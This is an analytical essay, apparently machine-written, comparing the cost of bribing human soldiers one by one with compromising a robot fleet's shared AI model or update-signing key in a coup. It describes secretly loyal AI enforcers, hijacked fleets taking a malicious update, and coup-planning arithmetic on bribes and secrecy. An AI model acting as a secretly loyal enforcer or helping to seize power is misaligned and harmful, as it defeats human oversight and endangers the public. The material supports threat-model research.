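# The cost of turning enforcers: bribing people one at a time versus compromising a shared machine model

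## What it means to turn an enforcer and how the cost is counted

A state's enforcers are the soldiers, police and, increasingly, drones and robots that use or threaten force on its behalf. An enforcer is turned if it no longer serves the state when it matters. Plotters and foreign powers have long turned human enforcers by bribing one officer or garrison at a time. Many machines, however, may run the same AI model, accept orders signed with the same cryptographic key (a secret number that proves an order is genuine) or take updates from the same server, and an attacker who gains control of that shared part may turn them all together. Whether machines make a force harder or easier to corrupt depends largely on what each route costs and how many enforcers it turns.

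Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, starts from the observation that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. It counts people's reluctance to follow illegal orders among the main historical checks on rulers. An opponent can exploit a ruler's dependence on enforcers by getting them to change sides. Suppose a government has 10,000 soldiers and a rebel has 4,000. If the government loses 3,000 soldiers in battle, it still has 7,000, and the rebel has lost men too. If those 3,000 change sides instead, each force has 7,000 without any fighting.

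Turning a few units can also bring over the rest. On the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, summarises the argument of Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side, so a coup succeeds when the whole army expects it to. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that the generals support them, or call the senior officers to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait for objections. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way if the remaining units cannot find out what the others think. It would fail against a majority whose members all knew that the others also backed the government.

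### Standing aside, stopping and obeying

An enforcer can be "turned" in three ways, which differ in price. It can stand aside, meaning that it could fight but does not. This is probably the cheapest thing to buy from a human officer, since he can mislay a message or ask for an order in writing, and he has an excuse if the plot fails. It can stop working, meaning that it can no longer fight, for instance because its crew has deserted or a mechanic has drained the fuel from the armoured cars. Empty fuel tanks leave evidence, so the people responsible will want more money for the added risk. Finally, it can obey the attacker and fight on the attacker's side. An officer who agrees to this commits treason openly and has to bring his soldiers with him.

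For machines, the costs probably rank differently. Stopping them should cost least, because a corrupt file or a dead radio link is enough and the attacker need not understand how the machines fight. To make them obey, the attacker must issue orders that they accept, keep a channel open for further orders and lock the owner out. Making them stand aside takes a subtle change, such as adding the attacker's vehicles to the list of friendly ones, because the machines must appear to work normally to their owner and still not act against the attacker. But this inaction may cost the attacker nothing if the designer has built cautious robots, whereas he would have had to buy it from human colonels. Davidson describes an automated army in which 10 percent of the machines are secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 percent default to inaction during a constitutional crisis, and he judges that the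 10 percent would be enough.

### A garrison commander and a false update

Piecemeal bribery means making separate deals with enforcers or their commanders. Suppose a plotter wants a capital city's garrison of 400 soldiers to stay in barracks on a certain night. He learns that the commander has debts and offers him $100,000 through a go-between. The commander accepts and keeps the soldiers in barracks by announcing an inspection for that evening. Most of the soldiers never hear of the deal. The plotter has neutralised all 400 by paying one person, but to turn the garrison across the river he must bribe another commander, who may report him.

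Suppose a police force has 10,000 patrol robots, all of which install any update that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. An attacker steals the signing key, signs a malicious update and sends it out through the usual channel. The signature is valid, so the robots install the update overnight. The next day they stand idle, shut down or accept the attacker's orders, depending on what the attacker wrote. This is a single-point compromise, and the robots that depend on the key form one fleet. A robot that was in the repair shop that night, or that runs older software, may be unaffected. The manufacturer could have made the theft harder with threshold signing, which makes an update valid only if at least *t* of *n* separate key-holders approve it, such as three of five.

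### Total, average and marginal cost

The total cost of turning some number of enforcers is everything the plotter gives up to do it. Average cost is that total divided by the number turned, and marginal cost is what turning one more enforcer adds to the total. A method with a high total cost may have a very low marginal cost.

The cost of turning an enforcer includes time and risk as well as money. Someone has to learn which commander has debts, or obtain a robot and study how it checks signatures. Both jobs take time, during which commanders change posts and manufacturers replace keys. Failed attempts also count, including money paid to people who keep it and do nothing. So does the plotter's risk of discovery. If discovery would cost the plotter the equivalent of $20 million, and one approach in twenty leads to it, each approach has an expected cost of $1 million from that risk alone,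 ten times the bribe in the example above.

The symbols below let the two routes be compared. The values are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | Bribe price: what one bribed person must receive, including cover for the risk of punishment | $100,000 |
| *g* | Following: the number of enforcers who go along with one bribed commander | 400 |
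| *d* | Delivery rate: the chance that a bribed person does what the plotter paid for | 0.5 |
| *q* | Exposure risk: the chance that someone reports one approach to a possible recruit | 0.05 |
| *F* | Entry cost: what one attempt at a single-point compromise costs, whatever the size of the fleet | $2 million |
| *s* | Success chance: the chance that one such attempt works | 0.1 |
| *r* | Reach: the share of the fleet that a successful compromise turns | 0.8 |
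| *N* | Force size: the number of enforcers in the force | 10,000 |
| *K* | Seizure threshold: the number a plotter must turn to decide a coup or a battle | 3,000 |
| *ρ* | Correlation: how far the turning of one enforcer goes with the turning of others | 0 (independent) to 1 (all or none) |

This bribery example leaves out the risk of discovery for now. If the plotter spends $200,000 on preparation and a bribe *b* of $100,000 on one commander who is certain to deliver a garrison of *g* = 400 soldiers, the total is $300,000, an average of $750 per soldier. A second garrison of the same size adds $100,000, so the marginal cost is *b*/*g*, or $250 per soldier, and the average falls to $500. If only half of bribed commanders deliver (*d* = 0.5), each bribe yields *d* × *g* = 200 soldiers on average, and the marginal cost rises to *b*/(*d* × *g*), or $500 per soldier.

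If the whole robot force is one fleet, one attempt costs *F* and turns *s* × *r* × *N* robots on average, which comes to 800. The average cost is therefore *F*/(*s* × *r* × *N*), or $2,500 per robot. That figure includes the failures. At one success in ten, the attacker can expect to spend $20 million for each success, which turns 8,000 robots. This assumes that the defender learns nothing from the failed attempts, which favors the attacker. If the police buy another thousand robots that trust the same key, the attacker's marginal cost for turning them is zero.

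Two forces can have the same average number of turned enforcers and very different chances of losing the state. Each attempt on the robots has a 90 percent chance of turning none and a 10 percent chance of turning 8,000, far above the threshold *K* of 3,000. The average is 800 per attempt. If 10,000 human enforcers each have an 8 percent chance of turning, independently of the others (*ρ* = 0), about 800 will turn, hardly ever more than 900, and the plotter will practically never reach 3,000. The stolen key moves *ρ* towards 1 because it is a common cause, one event or flaw that makes many units fail or turn together.

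### Military and police machines in late 2026

Most of the public evidence on machine enforcers comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both armies depend heavily on machines. Drones inflict up to 90 percent of Russia's casualties, according to The Week's *A killer robot revolution*, and remotely piloted drones dominate the front. Autonomy is much rarer. In Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, found no reliable count of drones with AI functions, but reports suggested to her that they make up a small percentage of the millions that the two sides have deployed. Most of these functions automate only part of an attack, with a person picking the target and software guiding the last stretch of the flight. Russia has reportedly fielded at least one type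 of drone, the V2U, designed to choose and attack targets by itself after launch. Ukraine's former defence minister said in July that his country had used a drone of this kind in Crimea but had not mass-produced it.

Ukraine's use of ground robots has grown fast, but few of the missions involve force. Ukrainian units ran more than 9,000 robot missions in March 2026 (KATC, *Ukraine's ground robots now running 9,000 missions a month*) and more than 25,000 in August (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*). In one brigade with its own robot battalion, about 19 in 20 tasks are logistics and evacuation and 2 percent are combat, according to Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*. Ukrainian officers claim that a robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days in late 2025, but Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot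 army will be crucial in 2026*, notes that soldiers operated it by remote control and that it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, and that other NATO countries were debating similar changes. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) covered a trial at Fort Bragg in August, in which American soldiers tested unmanned systems for breaching obstacles. None of this evidence covers police use. In the best-known case of police killing with a robot, in Dallas in 2016, officers steered the machine by remote control. The self-updating patrol fleet described above is hypothetical.

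No one has observed an attacker turning a whole machine force, so values for *F*, *s* and *r* have to come from estimates and from cases in related technology. One recent case comes close to the "stops working" result, though no enemy caused it. Ukraine steers many of its drones through Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service. In October 2026, Starshield receivers began to lose their connection above 100 miles per hour. *Ukraine accuses SpaceX of crippling drone missions as ties with US worsen* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian presidential adviser who said the limit came without warning and disrupted several missions. UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations could make it harder to repel the Russian* cites the Institute for the Study of War, whose Ukrainian military sources said they were losing more drones and cancelling missions.

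Who ordered the limit remains in dispute. *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?*, a Reuters explainer, reports that officials told Reuters the order came from inside the White House, while the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources named Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX. CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* reported that on 24 October Musk said SpaceX had throttled Starlink, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said both Starlink and Starshield were back to their earlier speeds. Associated Press' *Zelenskyy Says Starshield Restrictions Threaten Ukraine’s Energy Defenses Ahead of Winter* (2026) reported that by 15 November Zelenskyy was again complaining that interceptor drones lost contact at the same speed. A day later, Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, quoted soldiers who said the limits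 were still in place. Zelenskyy said that SpaceX denied any restriction and cited a technical issue.

Whoever imposed the limit presumably paid no more to hamper a thousand drones than to hamper one, so the marginal cost would have been near zero. However, the limit left much of the force unaffected. The drones that Ukraine sends against Russian oil refineries use other communication links and kept flying. No one else took command of the drones that lost their connection.

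In April 2025, Forethought judged that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup. That still appears to be true of Russia and Ukraine, though more because their systems have limited autonomy than because there are too few of them. An attacker who hijacked every ground robot in the brigade that Bidochko describes would mostly control machines that carry supplies, and an attacker who hijacked piloted drones would have to find pilots for them. Human infantry would also remain, even if robots take over a third of its forward roles, as one Ukrainian corps commander expects. But an attacker can disable machines that aren't autonomous. Forethought pictured a hacker who shuts down some systems and seizes others, and Starshield shows that a fault or a decision at one shared supplier can already ground part of a drone force. Other states may have gone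 further than Russia and Ukraine without publishing it.

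## What one bribe costs and what it buys

Real payments can provide a starting point for estimating the bribe price *b*. However, many published figures also cover something besides the person's cooperation, such as a helicopter or six weeks in a reception centre, and the most detailed records concern judges and politicians rather than soldiers.

### The least a commander will accept

If a garrison commander refuses a bribe, he keeps his post but stays with a government that may fall. If he accepts, he has the money but may lose his job, his freedom or his life, and he has betrayed people who trusted him. He will accept only if the bribe makes up the difference:

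*b* > *W* + *c* × *P* + *L* − *X*

*W* is the pay and privileges he expects to lose by accepting. *c* is the chance that the government catches him, and *P* is the punishment, measured by what he would pay to avoid it. *L* is the weight he gives to loyalty, measured by the sum that would just make up for the betrayal. *X* is what he expects to lose by staying on a losing side, and it is subtracted because it gives him a reason to switch even without payment.

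Suppose the commander expects to lose $240,000 in pay and privileges. He thinks the government has a 10 percent chance of catching him, and he would pay $2 million to stay out of prison, which adds $200,000. His loyalty adds another $160,000. He also thinks the government has a 20 percent chance of falling, which would cost him $500,000 if he stayed loyal, so staying loyal has an expected cost of $100,000. The least he will accept is $240,000 + $200,000 + $160,000 − $100,000, or $500,000. These values are invented, and no officer works out his price on paper, but the formula helps explain why real prices vary so much.

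### Pay rises, punishments and the fortunes of war

A ruler can raise *W* by paying his commanders more, though only pay above what they could earn elsewhere counts. If *W* rises by half, the bribe in the example goes up by $120,000. But the ruler does not know which commander a plotter will approach, so he has to pay all of them more. With 25 garrisons, he spends at least $3 million to raise the bribe for each one by $120,000.

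Harsher punishments cost him less, because he punishes only the people he catches. Doubling the punishment *P* adds $200,000 to the bribe, and so does doubling the chance of detection. The effect of each depends on the other, so if the government caught only one bribed officer in a hundred, doubling the punishment would add $20,000.

Harsh measures can also wear down loyalty. The Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, punished defection with death, and in late 1968 they killed the family of a defector near Can Tho. They burned leaflets inviting their soldiers to change sides and re-indoctrinated units after a senior member left. Koch (1973), in *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971*, a history written for the research organisation RAND, judged that these controls made soldiers under suspicion more resentful. The measures raised *c* × *P* but also lowered *L*, so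 the price of a defector may have risen less than the Viet Cong hoped.

The commander's view of who will win can matter more than pay or punishment. Suppose his estimate of the chance that the government falls rises from 20 to 80 percent. A fallen government cannot pay or punish him, so *W* drops to $60,000 and *c* × *P* to $50,000, while *X* rises to $400,000. The least acceptable bribe is now minus $130,000, so he would change sides without a bribe.

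Defections in South Vietnam rose and fell roughly as this would predict. The government's Chieu Hoi ("Open Arms") programme offered amnesty and help to insurgents who came over. In the first three months of 1967, 10,603 insurgents defected. Only 2,541 did in the same months of 1968, when the insurgents launched the Tet Offensive and promised that the war would end that year. The offensive failed, the government moved into insurgent-held areas, and in 1969 defections reached 47,023, the highest of any year. Koch adds that many fighters had put off leaving because the insurgents could hold their families hostage or take their land. Government control of a fighter's home village removed that part of the punishment.

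### What buyers have paid for individuals

Chieu Hoi is the largest case with a published cost per head. More than 194,000 people, both fighters and civilians, defected between 1963 and 1971. The programme spent about $14 on each defector between 1963 and 1965, $150 in 1966 and $350 in 1969. For 1967, Koch gives $250 in the summary and more than $350 in the main text. Dividing that year's budget of $9.9 million by its 27,178 defectors gives $364, so the higher figure is probably right.

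These sums mostly covered the processing and resettling of people. They paid for staff salaries, food, clothing, allowances, reception centres, job training, cement and roofing for new hamlets, and foreign advisers' vehicles. They also paid for armed teams of former insurgents who went into contested villages to persuade others. Only a small part resembled a bribe, such as the rewards for weapons that defectors brought with them.

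The cost rose mainly because the United States decided to spend more. In its first years the programme offered few benefits and did not always deliver them. American officials then concluded that it gave better value than any other operation in Vietnam, and Washington repeatedly told them that money was no object. They hired advisers, built centres and expanded training. Much of this spending did not depend on how many people defected. In 1968 the programme cost $22.9 million and received only 18,171 people, or about $1,260 per defector. In 1969 it cost $28.5 million, or about $606 per defector, well above the $350 that Koch reports. The rising figures are therefore not evidence that insurgents were holding out for more.

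They also don't show what an officer would have cost. Most defectors came from the lower ranks and left for personal reasons, including hardship, weariness and worry about their families. Many Viet Cong officers had started as peasants and stood to lose a status that the other side was unlikely to give them. In 1967 the Americans persuaded South Vietnam to promise senior defectors jobs that matched their experience, but its ministries mostly ignored the policy. The army did let former insurgent officers take an examination for an equivalent rank, but by the end of 1971 nobody had volunteered.

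Ukraine has set much higher prices, though for equipment. A law of April 2022 offered Russian soldiers up to $1 million for handing over military hardware, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian pilot who defected to Ukraine to receive $500,000 reward* (2023). The official list priced a tank at $100,000, according to AviationPros' *Kiev Says Russian Defector Pilot Has Received $500,000 Bonus* (2023). In August 2023 the pilot Maksim Kuzminov landed his Mi-8 helicopter at a Ukrainian airfield, and Ukraine's military intelligence service announced a reward of $500,000, the posted price for a helicopter and its pilot. Kuzminov might have accepted less, because he said that he opposed the invasion and his *L* may therefore have been below zero.

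Even so, Ukraine called Kuzminov the first Russian pilot to defect since the invasion, so the offer had stood for more than a year without attracting another. The punishment term probably explains much of this. Ukraine moved Kuzminov's family out of Russia before he flew, which protected them and removed one of his reasons to refuse. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian pilot who defected to Ukraine killed in Spain* (2024) reported that he was shot dead in Spain six months later, and The Irish Times' *Spain shooting* (2024) raised the possibility that Russia was behind it. Any pilot considering the same offer now has to weigh the risk of being murdered abroad, and the price presumably has to cover that risk.

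More recent prices are hard to find. In November 2025 the head of US Army intelligence, Lieutenant General Anthony Hale, warned soldiers about foreign agents who pose online as recruiters or consulting firms and offer "easy" money. *Foreign agents preying on disgruntled soldiers, Army intel chief warns* (Seck, 2025) reports that Hale linked the danger to a 43-day government shutdown that had left soldiers unsure of their pay. A soldier who doubts he will be paid has a smaller *W*. But the agents wanted information, so their offers would not show how much a soldier would take to stand aside in a coup or a battle.

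### What buyers have paid for commanders

The clearest prices for commanders come from Afghanistan in late 2001, when the CIA paid Taliban officers to change sides or go home. *CIA Led Way With Cash Handouts*, an excerpt from Woodward's book on the Bush administration's war planning, reports offers of $10,000 for a sub-commander with dozens of fighters and $50,000 for a commander with hundreds. If "dozens" means 50 and "hundreds" means 300, the offers come to about $200 per fighter for the smaller group and $170 for the larger. This suggests commanders could charge more for a larger following, although two prices are thin evidence.

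One negotiation shows the effect of *X*. A commander was offered $50,000 and asked for time to think. American special forces then directed a precision bomb to just outside his headquarters. The next day the offer was $40,000, and he took it. He might have taken the first offer anyway, so we can't tell how much the bomb was worth in dollars. But Afghan prices should not be taken as typical, because these officers were bargaining under heavy bombing with a side that looked likely to win.

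Other Afghan figures are higher, but much of that money hired men who already opposed the Taliban. The Los Angeles Times' *Operation Enduring Payouts* gives a going rate of $100,000 for warlords. Dawn, relaying a report in *The Washington Times*, wrote that more than 35 local commanders had each received $200,000, over $7 million in all. The CIA put its total cash spending on the ground at $70 million, including the cost of some field hospitals, and one of its senior officers calculated that the agency had bought off thousands of Taliban. Dividing the total by the number of Taliban bought off would not give a usable price per bribe, because a large part of the cash went to allies.

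Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States bribed senior Iraqi officers, and many of them chose not to defend their positions. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war, confirmed the payments and said he had letters from Iraqi generals that read "I now work for you." Buncombe (2003), in *US army chief says Iraqi troops took bribes to surrender*, found it unclear which officers had taken money, how many had done so and how much they received. A senior Pentagon official compared a bribe to a guided missile that achieves its aim without bloodshed, and noted that a cruise missile cost between $1 million and $2.5 million. That range is a rough ceiling on what the Pentagon would have thought a good deal, and the generals may have settled for far less.

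The effect of the Iraqi bribes is uncertain, as is their size. American forces also dropped millions of leaflets and telephoned and e-mailed Iraqi officers, and thousands of soldiers went home without any reported payment. John Pike, who ran the research group GlobalSecurity.org, thought the bribes were part of the explanation but saw no way to tell how large a part.

### Prices in writing

Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of Peru's secret police in the 1990s, bribed politicians, judges and media owners. He kept receipts and videotaped many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to work out what he paid each group between 1998 and 2000. Most politicians received between $5,000 and $20,000 a month, when a congressman's official pay was about $4,500 a month plus the same amount for expenses. Most senior judges received $5,000 to $10,000 a month,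 two or three times their salaries. The owners of the largest television channel received $1.5 million a month.

None of these people were soldiers, but the pattern is relevant to bribing officers. The formula gives the least a person will accept, and he can get more if the buyer can't easily do without him. Montesinos needed only some of the opposition's 69 members of Congress, so each had little bargaining power, and McMillan and Zoido argue that he paid politicians and judges only slightly more than their minimum. He needed every major television channel, because one honest broadcaster could expose him, so each owner could demand a large share of what the whole scheme was worth. By the same logic, a plotter who can use any three garrisons out of ten should be able to pay their commanders close to the minimum, but the commander of the only unit that guards the palace can ask for much more.

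Some people refused bribes. Baruch Ivcher, who owned another channel, said he had turned down $19 million. The government stripped him of his citizenship, and a compliant judge gave the channel to its minority shareholders.

US consumer prices have risen roughly elevenfold since 1963 and ninefold since 1969, and have nearly doubled since 2001. The conversions below are approximate.

| Payment | Amount at the time | In 2026 dollars | What the money covered |
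|---|---|---|---|
| Chieu Hoi, 1963–65 | $14 per defector | $150 | Basic processing |
| Chieu Hoi, 1967 | $250 to $350 per defector | $2,500 to $3,500 | Processing, training, resettlement |
| Chieu Hoi, 1969 | $350 per defector | $3,200 | The same, with more staff |
| Peruvian judges, 1998–2000 | $5,000 to $10,000 a month | $10,000 to $20,000 a month | Favourable rulings |
| Peruvian politicians, 1998–2000 | $5,000 to $20,000 a month | $10,000 to $40,000 a month | Votes, party switches, information |
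| Taliban sub-commander, 2001 | $10,000 | $19,000 | Defection with dozens of fighters |
| Taliban commander, 2001 | $50,000 | $94,000 | Defection with hundreds of fighters |
| Iraqi generals, 2003 | Unknown | Unknown | Not fighting |
| Kuzminov, 2023 | $500,000 | $540,000 | One pilot and one helicopter |

### Followers who may not follow

A bribed commander's following, *g*, may be far smaller than the number of people under his command. The two other crew members on board with Kuzminov knew nothing of his plan and did not join him, so his following was zero. According to Ukrainian media, they died after the landing.

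Soldiers' compliance depends heavily on what the plotter wants done. An order to stay in barracks for an inspection gives them no reason to refuse, so nearly all of them will comply. Soldiers ordered to fire on the presidential guard will realize what is going on, and each then faces a choice like the commander's, weighing his own punishment and loyalty but without a bribe. The Pentagon official who expected Iraqi generals to "call in sick" was buying inaction, for which a high *g* is plausible. Even then, some units fought out of what he described as duty and patriotism.

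It also matters who feeds and pays the soldiers. A senior CIA official told the Los Angeles Times that an Afghan warlord usually holds his men's loyalty by providing cash, housing and food. If he changes sides, his men's livelihood goes with him. In an army where the state pays soldiers directly and a ministry can replace an officer overnight, the men have less reason to follow. A deputy who suspects something can call the ministry and countermand the order, and *g* falls to almost nothing. The plotter may therefore have to bribe the deputy as well, which adds a second payment for the same soldiers. (An engineer who can sign updates for a robot fleet has no such deputies among the robots.)

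Commanders also cost more to bribe than privates because they have more pay to lose and usually face harsher punishment. Bribing the commander is still cheaper if he costs less than all his followers combined. At Afghan prices, $50,000 split among 300 fighters would have been only about $167 each.

### Taking the money and doing nothing

A plotter cannot enforce a bribe in court. A commander paid in advance has the money whether or not he keeps his soldiers in barracks, so the payment gives him no reason to deliver. On the night, he compares the risks of acting with the risks of doing nothing, and doing nothing is often safer. He can also report the plot, gain a promotion, and keep the advance if the government lets him. Reporting is more attractive when the ruler rewards informers, and each additional person the plotter approaches might do it.

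People the CIA paid in Afghanistan failed to deliver in several ways. A Pakistani intelligence official said that a shopkeeper in Peshawar and his partner took $50,000 for a tip about Osama bin Laden's whereabouts and disappeared. At Tora Bora in December 2001, hundreds of al-Qaeda fighters apparently escaped by buying safe passage from commanders whom the Americans were also paying for help. US officials suspected one of these commanders, Haji Mohammed Zaman, of inventing intelligence and inflating reports of enemy fighters to keep American money coming.

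Chieu Hoi provides a rough estimate of the delivery rate *d*. American advisers thought that only 8,000 to 10,000 of the first 16,000 defectors were genuine, which puts *d* between 0.5 and 0.63. At $14 a head, each genuine defector cost between $22 and $28. The estimate rests on the advisers' opinion, not a count, and it is easier to get an insurgent to give up and go home than to get a commander to act on a given night.

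Payment by results also led to fraud. In 1968 the programme began paying third parties to bring in defectors, and arrivals in the Mekong Delta soared. Officials later reclassified some of them as refugees or forced labourers who had never been insurgents, and found that others had taken part in schemes to collect the fees. Some people may also have been counted twice, because defectors who returned to their villages could be captured by the insurgents and then defect again.

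False defectors can waste money and, worse, help the enemy from inside. An investigation in 1968 and 1969 found little sign that the insurgents were infiltrating the programme on a large scale. In spring 1971, however, they overran 31 South Vietnamese militia outposts, up from nine in the same period of 1970. There were indications that agents had posed as defectors, joined the militias and helped their comrades take the posts.

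Buyers also break their promises. In November 1964 about 4,000 insurgents surrendered in one province after a propaganda campaign. The people receiving them had not heard about the campaign and had prepared no food, housing or medical care, and most of the insurgents left within a week. Each broken promise makes the next one less credible, and buyers have to offer more to a recruit who doubts he will be paid.

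Montesinos paid in monthly instalments, so that anyone who stopped cooperating lost the next payment. He also kept tapes and signed receipts that could ruin the people he bribed. The Iraqi generals' letters to Franks may have served a similar purpose, since Saddam Hussein would hardly have forgiven the generals for writing them. But this evidence could ruin Montesinos too. In September 2000 a television channel he had not bribed broadcast a tape of him paying a congressman $15,000, and the government soon fell.

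A judge can be paid in instalments because he can rule the right way every month, but a plotter needs a commander for only one night. The closest the plotter can come to instalments is to hold back most of the money until the commander has acted, as the CIA did when it promised some Afghan commanders several hundred thousand dollars for moving from one place to another. This should raise *d*, but it also raises the price. Suppose the commander whose minimum is $500,000 receives $100,000 in advance and thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the plotter will survive and pay the rest. The plotter then has to promise about $533,000 more, because the commander values that promise at only $400,000.

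### The cost per enforcer

The cost of each enforcer turned is *b* / (*g* × *d*), excluding preparation and the risk of exposure. With the sizes assumed above, the Afghan offers come to roughly $170 to $200 per fighter if every commander delivered, and twice that if only half did. A commander in a stable state should cost much more, because he has a career to protect and a government able to punish him. If he takes $500,000, has 100 soldiers who will follow him and has a 50% chance of delivering, each soldier turned costs $500,000 / (100 × 0.5), or $10,000.

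## How the cost of bribery changes with the number bribed

Bribing 60 commanders at $500,000 each would cost $30 million. If each commander has 100 followers and half of the commanders deliver, that turns 3,000 soldiers at $10,000 each. The cost per commander changes as the plot grows, however. Recruiting becomes more dangerous, because each person approached could report the plot. But once enough of the army seems to have turned, the remaining soldiers may follow without a bribe.

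### Sixty approaches or six thousand

Suppose each person the plotter approaches has the same chance *q* of reporting him and decides independently of the others. The chance that *k* approaches all stay secret is then (1 − *q*)^*k*. For 60 approaches, this is 55 percent if *q* is 1 percent and under 5 percent if *q* is 5 percent. A plotter who bribes soldiers one at a time has to approach 6,000 of them, since only half deliver, and he has practically no chance of keeping that secret at either value of *q*.

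| Who the plotter approaches to turn 3,000 | Approaches | Chance of secrecy, *q* = 1% | Chance of secrecy, *q* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders with 400 followers each | 15 | 86% | 46% |
| Commanders with 100 followers each | 60 | 55% | 4.6% |
| Single soldiers | 6,000 | Practically none | Practically none |

Money does little to raise this limit, because larger bribes help only if they make people less likely to talk. A plotter who wants at least an even chance of secrecy can approach at most 68 people if *q* is 1 percent, and 13 if it is 5 percent. This limit is a stronger reason to bribe commanders than the lower price per head, because a plotter who bribes a commander with 400 followers has to approach one person instead of 400.

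A careful plotter would also want more than 60 commanders. On average 30 of them deliver, which gives him exactly the 3,000 soldiers he needs, but if each delivers or fails independently, he will fall short about 45 percent of the time. With 80 commanders he would almost always have enough. At a *q* of 1 percent, the extra 20 approaches lower his chance of secrecy from 55 to 45 percent, but raise his chance of both staying secret and reaching 3,000 soldiers from 30 to 44 percent. At a *q* of 5 percent, they lower his chance of achieving both from 2.5 to 1.6 percent.

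The formula assumes that each person approached decides independently whether to report the plot, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose that in half of all armies nobody would report a plot, while in the other half each person has a 10 percent chance of doing so. The average chance is still 5 percent, but a plot that approaches 60 people now stays secret about half the time instead of one time in 22. Officers who serve under the same bad ruler may well share a willingness to keep quiet. Other departures from the formula make exposure more likely. The plotter will probably start with friends and people who hold grudges, so *q* rises as he works down his list, and a long plot gives early recruits months to change their minds.

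The values of 1 and 5 percent are invented. The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center gives a rough idea of how often plots fail early. It lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, and 281 of them, about one in four, are "conspiracies", presumably plots that came to light before anyone acted. That share can't be converted into a value for *q*, because nobody knows how many people those plotters had approached, and abandoned plots may have left no record.

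### When the others join without a bribe

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how a few people can set off a crowd. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before he will. Someone with a threshold of zero will start a riot alone, and someone with a threshold of 50 joins only when 50 others are already rioting.

Suppose a capital has ten garrisons, and each commander will turn once a certain number of the others have. These thresholds are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Nobody has a threshold of zero, so nobody turns first. The commander with a threshold of 10 would never turn unpaid, because there are only nine others. If the plotter bribes him, the commander with a threshold of 1 follows. Two garrisons have then turned, which is enough for the commander with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have turned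 for the price of one bribe.

A small change in one commander's threshold can stop the others from following. If the commander with a threshold of 1 retires and his successor has a threshold of 2, the same bribe turns only one garrison, though the average threshold has risen only from 5.5 to 5.6. Two armies can therefore be almost equally discontented, yet one collapses while the other loses a single garrison. The result also depends on whom the plotter bribes. In the original ten garrisons, he would have wasted his money on the commander with a threshold of 1, who would have followed any other garrison that turned. The next commander needs to see two garrisons turn, so the bribe would have turned only one.

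A garrison commander usually can't see what the other garrisons are doing, so he acts on what he believes about them. Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice is to do what he expects the others to do. On AXRP, Davidson describes two stable outcomes. In one, officers may obey a government they hate because each correctly expects the others to arrest him if he rebels. In the other, everyone expects the army to accept the plotters, so opposing them is dangerous, and a government that most officers preferred can fall.

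A commander's price falls as he loses confidence in the government, and in a coup that confidence depends on what he expects the other commanders to do. Suppose he would gain $300,000 if he and the rest of the army stay loyal, because he likes the government. He would gain $100,000 if he and the rest join the coup. He would lose $1 million if he ends up on the opposite side from the others. If *p* is the chance he gives to the others joining, the bribe that would make him join is

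$1.3 million − *p* × $2.4 million

If he thinks nobody else will join, he wants $1.3 million. At a *p* of 30 percent he wants $580,000, and above about 54 percent he joins without a bribe, although he still prefers the government.

Plotters can raise *p* cheaply only in public, which is why they make the radio announcement. Davidson points out that they must not exaggerate their support, and that captured buildings and the silence of possible opponents make their claim of support more credible. Officers who oppose the coup rarely compare views, because asking around is dangerous if the new regime lasts.

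The cost of bribing each additional enforcer therefore rises while the plot is secret and can fall to nothing once it is public. A plotter has to recruit enough people in secret to make his announcement credible, which may be far fewer than the seizure threshold *K*. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. But if a loyal general broadcasts first, soldiers who were ready to join the plot will stay in barracks.

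### Paying only for the deciding vote

A briber can also exploit the fact that one person's choice rarely decides the outcome. Dal Bó (2007) showed in *Bribing Voters* that an outsider can sometimes, at almost no cost, get a group to approve something that harms all its members. In Dal Bó's example, three neighbours own a green area, and a developer wants to buy it for very little and cover it with houses. She needs two of the three votes. Suppose the sale would harm each neighbour by the equivalent of $50,000. She offers each of them a penny for a yes vote, plus $50,000 if that vote is decisive.

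Each neighbour does better by voting yes, however the other two vote. If both vote no, the sale fails whatever he does, and voting yes earns him a penny. If both vote yes, he loses $50,000 whatever he does, and voting yes still earns him a penny. If they split, his yes vote sells the land, but the developer compensates him for his loss and he is still a penny ahead. All three therefore vote yes and none of the votes is decisive, so the developer pays three cents, whereas she would have had to pay a single owner $50,000.

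Dal Bó proves this for groups of any size and for any voting rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive, so the briber must pay every voter the full amount. Coup plotters must likewise pay the full amount to any commander whose unit they cannot do without.

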